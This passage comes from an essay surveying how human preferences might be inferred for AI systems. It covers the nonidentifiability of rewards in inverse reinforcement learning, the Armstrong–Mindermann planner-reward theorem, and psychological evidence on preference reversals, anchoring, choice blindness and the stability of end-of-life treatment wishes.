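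One reply is that the choice of procedure may matter little, because many reasonable procedures might give the same result. Nobody has shown this, and the order of a person's experiences can change what she ends up wanting. A more modest reply is that partial agreement is often enough. None of the woman's plausible later selves would want to spend her life eating bricks, so we can say that this would be a mistake for her without knowing whether she should prefer scholarship or family. The same holds for humanity if nearly everyone's extrapolated wishes rule out some catastrophes.

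A different reply is that we can choose the procedure ourselves. On this view, the woman can treat her possible later selves as advisors and decide how much to trust each one. If she learned that ten years of careful reflection would make her cruel, she could deny that cruelty is what she truly wants. Deferring to reflection is also riskier for people with firm convictions, who could lose what they care about most, than for people unsure of their values, who may have much to gain.

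This seems to me the most plausible reply for one person, but it gives up the claim that her true values were there to be discovered. It is also harder to apply to a group, because "ours" leaves open who chooses. Yudkowsky's answer was to imagine advising programmers whose values he abhorred, such as terrorists who sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake, and then to follow that advice himself. He would tell them to include everybody and not to trust their present views. This rules out procedures that favour their designers, but it doesn't settle every disagreement about which procedures are fair. The villagers could all put themselves in one another's place and still disagree about whether to count votes or add up the strength of their preferences.

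## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to start from a detailed model of each person's mind, but an observer usually has only a record of what the person did. Computer scientists use a method called inverse reinforcement learning to infer what someone wants from such a record. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores whatever happens, and a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high total score. In the inverse problem, the researcher starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

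*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this work alongside a closely related method in economics. Both methods assume that people try to maximise their expected reward over time, although their choices look partly random to an observer. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the estimates improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

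*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that the inferred rewards must be correct when the aim is to understand a person's preferences. Someone who only wants to imitate a good driver, however, does not need to know what the driver wants.

### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Even if a person is perfectly rational, many reward functions fit her behaviour. Suppose a woman leaving her office can go straight home, which is worth 5 to her, or go to the gym first. She discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a reward that comes one step later counts for nine tenths as much. She always goes to the gym, and here are two explanations:

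| | Going to the gym | Getting home from the gym | Total value of the gym route |
|---|---|---|---|
| She enjoys exercise | 2 | 4 | 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6 |
| She hates exercise but loves having finished it | −7 | 14 | −7 + 0.9 × 14 = 5.6 |

Both explanations make the gym route worth 5.6, so both predict that she will take it. The second comes from the first by a change that computer scientists call potential shaping. If *R(s, a, s′)* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s′*, and *γ* is the discount factor, the new reward is

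*R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)*,

where *Φ* assigns any number we like to each state. Here *Φ* is −10 at the gym and 0 elsewhere, which takes 9 from the first leg and adds 10 to the second. Once she discounts the 10, the two changes cancel out. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out a theorem that behaviour alone can determine the reward function only up to a change of this kind, even when the observer knows the discount factor and how actions lead to outcomes.

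Watching her in a different environment can help. Suppose roadworks delay the journey home from the gym, so that she discounts the reward for that journey twice, but she does not mind the wait. If she enjoys exercise, the gym route is now worth 2 + 0.81 × 4, or 5.24, and she still takes it. If she hates exercise, it is worth −7 + 0.81 × 14, or 4.34, and she goes straight home. An observer of a rational person can remove this ambiguity if there is enough variety in how actions lead to outcomes.

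Multiplying all her rewards by the same positive number also leaves her choices unchanged, no matter how many environments the observer sees. This doesn't matter if we only want to know which option she prefers. But the villagers who wanted to add up the strengths of their preferences could not have learned those strengths from choices alone.

### Planners and rewards

People also make mistakes, and an observer who does not know which of their choices are mistakes faces a harder problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the product of two things. The reward function, *R*, represents what she wants. The planner, *p*, turns wants into actions and contains all her rationality, biases and blunders. If *π* stands for her policy, meaning what she does in each situation, then

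*p(R) = π*.

The observer sees *π* and has to work out both *p* and *R*. Suppose a woman always takes tea when a host offers her tea or coffee. At least three kinds of person would do this:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
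| Hard-wired: takes tea whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

A woman who chooses tea may be rational and like it, anti-rational (always picking what she likes least) and dislike it, or hard-wired to choose it and indifferent. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour works in every case.

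More observations do not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the woman would do in every situation. The anti-rational explanation fits her choices in every café as well as the rational one does. It also fits what she says, since speaking is a kind of behaviour. An anti-rational woman who dislikes tea and wants people to know it will tell everyone that she loves it.

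*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about personal archives. Suppose two possible worlds would produce exactly the same archive, however long, but the person prefers a different action in each. Any procedure that reads only the archive must give the same answers with the same probabilities in both worlds. If it picks the right action 70% of the time in one world, it can do so at most 30% of the time in the other, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The result applies only if the archives are indistinguishable. A reliable statement from the person, an experiment, or a good reason to rule out one of the worlds can show which action the person prefers.

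Armstrong and Mindermann show that we cannot use the woman's behaviour to infer what she wants without an assumption about how she turns wants into actions. They compare this to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is. The woman may still like tea very much, since neither proof shows that there is no fact about what a person wants.

### Why simplicity does not help

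It is natural to reply that the anti-rational explanation is needlessly complicated, and that we should prefer the simplest one that fits. Scientists rely on this principle all the time, since any finite set of measurements fits endless theories. Armstrong and Mindermann tested it by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that generates both the planner and the reward. Their argument goes roughly like this:

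1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can work out the behaviour by applying one to the other, so no explanation can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour.
2. The hard-wired explanation consists of that description plus a reward of zero everywhere, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.
3. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward in any explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.
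4. An explanation that we would find reasonable has to include a lot of detail about the person's biases, so it is probably longer than the hard-wired one.

The last step is a conjecture supported by examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect called anchoring bias. A full account of someone's wants would have to state how strong this bias is in that person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. For example, Americans and Indians give systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so which explanation seems reasonable depends partly on who is judging.

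The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any program we chose the shortest. But even if the conjecture were false, the third step would still hold, and that step alone prevents us from using simplicity to determine whether the woman likes tea or hates it.

A critic could object that a similar argument would show that computers have no files. A complete description of the circuits need not mention files, and there are endless strange rules one could invent for reading files into them, yet anyone can open a folder and see the files. Perhaps part of what "wanting tea" means is likewise that people who want tea tend to go and get it. If so, someone who always avoids coffee does not secretly want it, and the anti-rational woman is not a serious possibility. This is a good reason to dismiss her, but it does not help us choose between two explanations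 that both describe ordinary people.

### The poker player

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of this. Alice is playing Bob at poker and must either call, matching his bet so that they compare hands, or fold and let him take the pot. She has a full house, a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently.

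Alice may want to win money, or she may want to attract Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. She may estimate his hand from the odds, which suggest it is weaker than hers, or from his manner, which suggests it is stronger.

| | Thinks Bob's hand is weaker | Thinks Bob's hand is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to win money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

When she calls, either she wants the money and expects to win, or she wants Bob and expects to lose. Her choice rules out the other two combinations of motive and belief, but doesn't on its own show which motive she has. Similarly, when the woman turned down a job the second time it was offered, it was unclear whether her beliefs or her values had changed.

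We could usually tell what Alice wants from her other behaviour, such as how she responds when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong says that this is because we already make many assumptions about how people work. Without those assumptions, we could not rule out an Alice who wants Bob but behaves in every situation exactly like one who wants money. Such an agent is possible, though she does not fit our idea of a human being.

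Another way to find out would be to look inside her head. Armstrong and Mindermann describe two programs Alice might be running. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Even if both programs always chose the same action, anyone who could read the program would know what she wanted, but only if its labels meant what they appear to mean. A brain has no such labels, so this method would not work on a real person as it does on the program.

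### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring wants from behaviour requires a normative assumption about what counts as a mistake or a real want. The behaviour itself cannot supply this assumption.

The theorem rules out inferring what people want without making assumptions, yet people do infer one another's wants every day, often correctly. Armstrong thinks they succeed because they share many of the necessary assumptions. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that a man who is shouting and throwing punches is angry, and that being drunk impairs a person's judgement. Armstrong calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and in everyday experience the shared assumptions do work well for ordinary people in ordinary situations.

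He does not expect them to work in unfamiliar cases, such as people who have radically altered their own minds. If he is right, they may also fail for the idealised people Yudkowsky wanted an AI to model. We have no experience of working out what such people want, and nobody could check the result by asking them.

Giving a machine these shared assumptions is also difficult. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that learning how people interpret one another is no easier than learning what they want, because the method of interpretation is hidden in their behaviour in the same way. Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but thought neuroscience might eventually identify the models people use and which outcomes they mark as better or worse. The commenter doubted that this could happen within ten years, and pointed out that someone would still have to define which parts of a brain's activity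 count as its own judgements. This definition is needed because a person's brain also models other people's likes and dislikes.

One possible normative assumption is that regret shows what a person really wanted. This gives the right answer for the man who drank petrol, and for a woman who buys a sports car and wishes by the weekend that she had bought a van. It also makes simplicity useful again, because if we take her word about what she regrets, and her choices nearly always match what her regrets show she wanted, the simplest explanation is that she is fairly rational.

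But the assumption fails in several ordinary cases. A guest who tells her host that she wishes she had chosen his soup may only be polite. Someone who turns down a foolish bet may regret it when the horse wins, although she was right to refuse. Some people regret whatever they choose. And Deborah, whose child will probably develop cancer because she did not wait three months to conceive, will never regret having that child. We could reasonably count only sincere regrets about the choice itself, not about bad luck. But then we need to know when people are sincere and what they would have been right to choose, which is much of what we hoped to learn from regret.

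We could instead assume that people want what they say they want. But poker players and admirers have obvious reasons to lie, and honest people can be wrong about themselves. A commenter on Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. For example, many people put off saving for retirement but approve of saving more, and the gap may reveal a bias. We would still have to assume that their approval is closer to what they want than their actions are.

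A third candidate is to label some examples of biases that nearly everyone recognises and let an algorithm generalise from them. In the post, Armstrong says a few labels might be enough for the algorithm to learn what a preference is, and it could then learn much more from novels and psychology papers. But he says preferences and biases might also be too entangled for a few examples to separate them. He argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. Suppose a man will pay more for wine when music is playing, and also when he has just seen a large number. Most of us would call the first effect a taste and the second a bias (anchoring), but in both cases his purchases show only that his surroundings affect what he pays.

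Giving an algorithm more to read would not necessarily fix this. An algorithm that does not yet have a concept of preference may treat a psychology paper as one more example of human behaviour, and learn to predict such papers without learning what they are about. Economists who practise preference purification, which tries to recover latent preferences by removing the effects of error from choices, also have to decide what counts as an error.

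### When the assumed planner is slightly wrong

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that there is no guarantee that a small mistake in an otherwise sensible planner will lead to only a small mistake about what the person wants. They measure how different two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that the two rank all ways of behaving in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and 0.5 means that they are almost unrelated. Most pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart, so an inferred reward at that distance from the true one is about as good as a random guess.

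They prove that if the researcher gets the discount factor even slightly wrong, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5. For example, suppose the researcher assumes a factor of 0.9 for the woman who goes to the gym, but the true one is 0.8. At 0.9, the two explanations of her behaviour are equally good, so the researcher may choose the one in which she hates exercise. At 0.8, that explanation makes the gym route worth only −7 + 0.8 × 14, or 4.2, and implies that she should go straight home. If she actually enjoys exercise, the gym is still the better choice at 5.2, so an assistant that combined the inferred rewards with her true discount factor would wrongly send her home.

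A smaller error can have the same effect. If the true factor is 0.89, the researcher could have inferred rewards of −88 for going to the gym and 104 for getting home from it. These also give 5.6 at the assumed 0.9, but only 4.56 at 0.89. Such rewards look absurd, and a researcher with good grounds for excluding them would avoid this particular mistake, but she would need some other source of information about which rewards are plausible.

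Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for mistakes about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse, leaving the inferred ranking almost the reverse of the true one. A woman who very slightly prefers tea and one who very slightly prefers coffee make nearly the same choices, so a small recording error could make one look like the other. Ruling out very faint preferences does not remove the problem.

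Boltzmann rationality, a common model of noisy choice, assumes that people usually pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones. A parameter called *β* controls how reliably they choose well. Assuming the wrong *β* only stretches or shrinks all the inferred rewards, which leaves their order unchanged. This holds if *β* is the same for every choice, but people may be more biased about some questions than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying *β* when training AI systems on human feedback, so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less, but someone has to decide which answers those are.

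These are worst-case results, so a single bad example is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the inferred reward might still be close to the true one in most cases. They also report experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors, but a more accurate model reduced them. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from simulated games. Its method used players' moves to infer what they wanted, with one of the five features that mattered to them left out. The errors were larger than with all five features, but they shrank as the data increased, and the method still predicted the players' moves fairly well. Real people probably depart from a researcher's model in more ways than one missing feature.

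Another approach is to compare several people who make different mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) aims to recover the true rewards from a group in which nobody acts optimally. If several drivers all want to reach the station quickly but have different bad habits, comparing them may rule out explanations that would fit any one of them alone. The comparison will not expose a mistake they all share unless the researcher already has a reason to consider it a mistake.

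People may also make poor choices because they are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. They first assume only that she learns well enough for her average loss from bad choices to shrink towards zero. An observer can then do well at identifying her favourite just by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the other kinds of film. Once she watches only thrillers, her choices no longer show whether she would rather see a comedy or a documentary.

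They can guarantee more if they assume that she keeps choosing with some Boltzmann-style randomness, because how often she picks each kind of film then reflects how much she likes it. Both versions assume that her true rewards are fixed from the start and she only has to discover them. But if watching thrillers creates her taste for them, her early choices may be accurate evidence of what she wanted then, rather than failed attempts to choose what she wants now.

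## Asking the same person more than once

An observer who has only a record of a person's past choices must guess which were mistakes, but an experimenter can ask her again. If she already has a settled preference and her answers reflect it, she should give the same answer however and whenever someone asks, apart from the occasional slip.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked students about pairs of bets like this one:

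| | Chance of winning | Amount to win | Amount to lose otherwise | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

We can find out which of two bets someone prefers by letting her choose, or by giving her a ticket for each and asking for the lowest price at which she would sell it. The two methods should agree, because she should want more money for giving up the bet she prefers.

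In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in six pairs and, about an hour later, priced each bet separately. They chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never showed it.

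No money was at stake, so the students may not have tried hard. In a later experiment, 14 students played the bets for money. They made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still reversed at least once.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed one student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. He had also priced each bet three times, asking 400 points each time for the safe bet and 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. He was fairly consistent within each method, but he ranked the safe bet higher when choosing and the long shot higher when pricing.

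A trader could exploit this. Suppose the student buys the long shot for 550 points, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sells that for 400. He now has neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the trader can begin again. The experimenters interviewed 11 students, six of whom changed an answer after a little persuasion. They explained a scheme of this kind, called a money pump, to the other five. Three then changed an answer, and two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt.

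### Whether slips explain the reversals

Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether random slips could produce these results. Let *p* be the probability that a student truly prefers the safe bet, *r* the probability of a slip in choosing, and *s* the probability of a slip in pricing. The two kinds of inconsistency should then occur with these probabilities:

*P(choose safe, price long shot higher) = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)*

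*P(choose long shot, price safe higher) = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s*

The observed rates were 42.5% and 3.1%. Slips alone can produce unequal rates, because the difference between the two formulas is *(2p − 1)(s − r)*. If 80% of students preferred the safe bet, and slipped 5% of the time in choosing and 35% in pricing, the rates would be about 27% and 9%. But then most students would choose the safe bet, and most would price it higher. Their choices actually split almost evenly, and 88% of their prices favoured the long shot. For slips alone to explain all the results, *p(1 − p)* would have to be 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25.

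Students who tossed a coin whenever they had to choose would also have split almost evenly. But most said they had more than a slight preference, and their preferences were just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price bets in a different way from how they choose between them. When someone prices a bet, she starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. When she chooses, she can compare the bets directly. An experiment with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets supports this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but this difference in prizes had almost no relation to their choices. The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

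Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same effect outside the laboratory, among casino patrons in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott varied the procedure in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), and the reversals persisted. Among people who had chosen the safe bet, the rate of reversal was 56% without financial incentives and 70% with them, although later work has questioned whether this measure shows that incentives increased reversals.

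Slips may still partly explain the reversals. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals both to the way people have to respond and to randomness in their choices. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed for preferences that vary randomly from one occasion to the next, and found that people's answers followed a regular pattern within each kind of task but differed between kinds.

### Arbitrary numbers

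The prices people say they would pay are also subject to anchoring bias. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed 55 business students six products. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that price for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

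Students tended to offer more for the better of two wines, whatever their digits. So they may have had a genuine preference between the wines but no settled view of what either was worth in dollars.

Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues found in 2010 that people with higher cognitive ability were less susceptible but not immune. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only very weak effects on prices for ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Arbitrary numbers probably affect prices in some settings, but the keyboard result is a poor guide to the effect's usual size.

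### Defending an answer one did not give

In an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and said which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but in three of the 15 trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. The participants noticed at most 26% of these swaps. In many of the cases they missed, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

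Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) tried something similar with moral opinions. They gave 160 people a questionnaire that secretly reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. When the participants discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

These results are good evidence that people can invent reasons after the fact, but weaker evidence that they had no preference to begin with. Someone may slightly prefer one face, not remember it well, and trust the experimenter to hand her the right photograph. To show that she had no preference, the experimenter would also need to let her choose again several times, without tricks.

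Asking someone to defend an answer may also change her preference. Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who accepted altered answers about politics as their own moved towards those answers, and that some of this change lasted at least a week. A later survey could then show a steady preference that the earlier one had created.

### Constructed or discovered?

Psychologists such as Slovic concluded that people often construct preferences when someone asks for them, using whatever the question brings to mind. On this view, the student with the two bets had several considerations, and each method led him to weigh them differently, so neither answer misreported a single ranking he already held.

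In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Plott argued that people discover what they want through reflection and practice. Their early answers may be impulsive or mistaken, but experience and feedback bring their behaviour closer to preferences they already have. If he is right, researchers should give more weight to what people do after practice than to their first responses.

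*The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996) provides the best evidence for Plott's view. Cox and Grether asked people to choose between bets and to value them in a second-price auction, where the price depends on the second-best bid, so bidders have no reason to misstate what an item is worth to them. Reversals appeared in the first round, with or without financial incentives. After five rounds with immediate feedback, people's bids were generally consistent with their choices, and the expected kind of reversal was no longer more common than the opposite kind.

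Repetition alone did not have the same effect. People who set prices individually gave similar results to those in the auction in the first round, but different results by the fifth. The auction may have helped people discover their preferences, or just taught them how to bid. *Preference Discovery* separates these two kinds of learning, which Braga and Starmer (2005) call value learning and institutional learning in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*. A woman who has to lose a few bets before she knows how much she dislikes losing is still learning her preferences, whereas one who bids too much because she misunderstands the rules already knows what she wants.

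The auction may also have changed what people were willing to pay. A bidder who keeps seeing a bet sell for 300 points may come to think it is worth about 300. *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* raises this possibility in its title. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Chris Starmer reported in 2009 that market experience removes some anomalies but creates others.

An experimenter could test this by repeatedly showing one group a market price of 300 points for the bet and a similar group a price of 600. If people were discovering preferences they already had, both groups should end up valuing the bet at about the same amount. If the group shown the higher price continued to value it more, the market prices had helped shape what they wanted.

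Daniel Kahneman, who studied such inconsistencies with Amos Tversky, rejected Plott's hypothesis. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky had earlier made a similar claim, that people would normally correct their departures from standard decision theory if they could. But wanting to be consistent does not determine which answer to keep. The student with the two bets could lower his price for the long shot or start choosing it, and either change would protect him from the money pump.

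It is most plausible that people discover their preferences through practice when they can try the options many times and soon find out what they are like. Someone can learn in an afternoon whether she enjoys a game of chance, but she can't learn her preferences about dying this way.

### Error, construction and change

When a researcher asks a question again months later, the person may also have changed her mind. Varying both the method and the time between questions helps to separate the possible explanations. If only one of them were at work, the researcher would expect roughly these results:

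| Explanation | Same question, minutes later | Different method, same day | Same question, months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Some answers differ | Answers differ only as much as slips in the two methods would predict | About as many answers differ as after a few minutes |
| Construction that depends on the method | Few answers differ | Many answers differ, mostly in one direction | Few answers differ |
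| Real change | Few answers differ | Few answers differ | Many answers differ, and the new ones tend to last |

If 10% of a group's answers differ when the researcher repeats a question within an hour, and 30% differ after six months, random slips alone are unlikely to explain the increase. Asking more than twice also helps. A person who answers *A, A, B, B, B* has probably changed her mind, while one who answers *A, B, A, B, A* is probably undecided or careless.

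But a person who constructs her answer from the same cues every time will look as steady as someone with a latent preference. If her mood affects her answer, and she is cheerful in March and miserable in June, she will appear to have changed her mind. People may also remember what they said an hour ago and repeat it, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

### Moral judgements over several days

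*Moral Change or Noise?* repeatedly asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight facts, including number of children, years of life the transplant would add, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and six of these pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise.

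They analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, spaced about two days apart on average. For each repeated pair, they measured how often a person departed from their own more frequent choice. The average ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when the facts conflicted.

These rates are higher than they may appear. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would depart from their usual answer only about 35% of the time, because their usual answer would be whichever side came up more often. Someone who gives their usual answer to a question 80% of the time has a test–retest agreement, meaning how often two of their answers match, of only 68%.

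The researchers argue that the changes were not just random noise, because people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. But random error could produce the same pattern, because a person with fixed values who occasionally misjudges the facts will make more mistakes when the patients seem nearly equal to her.

Their evidence of change over time is stronger. They fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session and tested how often the models from different sessions agreed. The further apart the sessions were, the less the models agreed, although the correlation was small (−0.12). If random slips explained all the disagreement, it should not depend on the time between sessions.

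People with the steadiest answers came to rely more on whichever fact already mattered most to them. Another group, of 153 people, gave unsteady answers and changed how much weight they put on each fact from one session to the next.

The researchers would give later answers more weight if practice had helped people work out what mattered to them. But if people had simplified their decisions because they were tired, an AI system should follow their earlier, more careful answers. People whose answers keep changing may need more practice before their preferences are well formed. Or they may want to judge each case on its own, and a system could then use their present views and point out the inconsistencies.

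A list of answers does not show why someone changed their answers, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons. This should help, but the experiments on choice blindness show that people can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. In the kidney study, people with steady answers tended to say they considered more facts than their choices reflected.

### Wishes about the end of life

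The people in the kidney study were deciding about imaginary patients. Many people write down their wishes about their own treatment in case they later become too ill to speak for themselves. A doctor who follows such a document assumes the patient would still give the same answer.

Reviews seem to disagree about how stable end-of-life preferences are. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found 24 studies with usable figures, and in 17 of them more than 70% of preferences were stable. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 newer studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of these, at least half the patients changed their wishes.

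Part of the disagreement comes from how the newer review counts changes. It classes a patient as unstable if he changes his answer even once, and the studies asked between two and seven times. Suppose nobody ever changes his mind, but each patient has a 10% chance of giving the wrong answer each time. After two interviews, 18% of patients would be classed as unstable, and after seven, 52% would be.

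In the good-quality studies, each additional interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their answers. Longer studies showed no similar rise. Real changes should accumulate over time even if nobody asks about them, while random errors accumulate with each round of questions, so this pattern suggests that random error explains some of the instability. The evidence is weak because the analysis included only 15 studies.

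Some patients' preferences changed after their health, mood or understanding did, a pattern that random error does not explain. Patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to switch to aggressive treatment, and correcting the misunderstanding might reverse that change. Patients who felt hopeless were more likely to switch to putting quality of life above living longer. This change is harder to interpret, because despair may have distorted their judgement or they may have understood their situation better than before.

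In *Treatment goals and changes over time in older patients with non-curable cancer*, 12 of 14 patients in a late phase of the disease changed their goals, compared with 4 of 15 in an early phase. New symptoms and events such as the death of a close relative seemed to prompt some of these changes. The study was too small to establish how common such changes are, but it shows why an answer given early in the disease may be a poor guide to what the patient wants later.

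Broad aims can be steadier. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, 82 frail older people rated six aims up to three times over 24 weeks. Most participants consistently rated five of the aims as important, including comfort and independence. But a patient can value both throughout and still change her mind about an operation that would make her more independent but cause months of pain.

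Auriemma and colleagues found that wishes to refuse treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it, and that seriously ill people tended to have more stable preferences than older people without serious illness. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to make decisions when they arise, rather than relying on a document written in advance. That advice does not help patients who can no longer take part in decisions. For them, an earlier answer may be the best evidence available.

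### Judging an illness before and after having it

*The stability of treatment preferences* notes that much of the research on treatment wishes asks people to imagine an illness. NEJM Clinician describes a survey that asked 818 physicians, in 1999 and again three years later, what treatment they would want if brain damage left them unable to recognise people or speak understandably. Even if a physician gave the same answer both times, she would still be predicting what she would want in a condition she had never experienced.

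Such predictions are often too gloomy. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) compared 49 people on kidney dialysis with 49 similar healthy people, asking each about their mood several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were about equally good, but the healthy people predicted that dialysis would make them much less happy. The study compared different people, so it can't show how any one person's judgement changed when she fell ill.

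Richard Lucas (2007) used long-running surveys in Germany and Britain, which followed the same people over time, to compare their life satisfaction before and after they became disabled. Their satisfaction fell and, on average, recovered little. This does not necessarily contradict the dialysis study, because a person can be in a good mood most of the day and still be dissatisfied with her life as a whole. Neither mood nor life satisfaction directly measures what people prefer, since a man on dialysis may be as cheerful as his neighbour and still badly want a transplant.

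People who come to think better of life with an illness may have learned that it is less painful or restrictive than they feared, which is a belief-driven change. They may have come to care less about things they can no longer do, which is a taste change and perhaps an adaptive preference. Or they may now mean something different by "a good day". Comparing their ratings before and after does not distinguish between these explanations.

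It can help to ask a third time, after people recover. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) compared people living with a colostomy, in which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did. Both groups had experienced it, so lack of experience cannot explain the difference. The former patients may have remembered the colostomy as worse than it was, or the current patients may have adapted in ways that recovery undid. Researchers could find out whether patients' memories had changed by following the same people from before the operation until after its reversal and recording how they felt throughout. This would not show whether a healthy person who refuses the operation in advance should give more weight to her present values or to those she would have while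 living with its results.

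## What purchases and clicks reveal

Economists rarely interview the same shopper several times, but they have enormous records of what people buy. These records have the same problem as repeated interviews, because people's choices also depend on how the options are presented.

In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler offered some students a choice between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first, then asked whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Every student could leave with either the mug or the money, yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for those asked to choose and $7.12 for those asked to sell. The usual explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that having just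 received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But we still can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Hunger has a similar effect. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) let workers choose a free snack that would arrive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something like a Mars bar than those who chose just after lunch, even when the snack would arrive at the same time of day.

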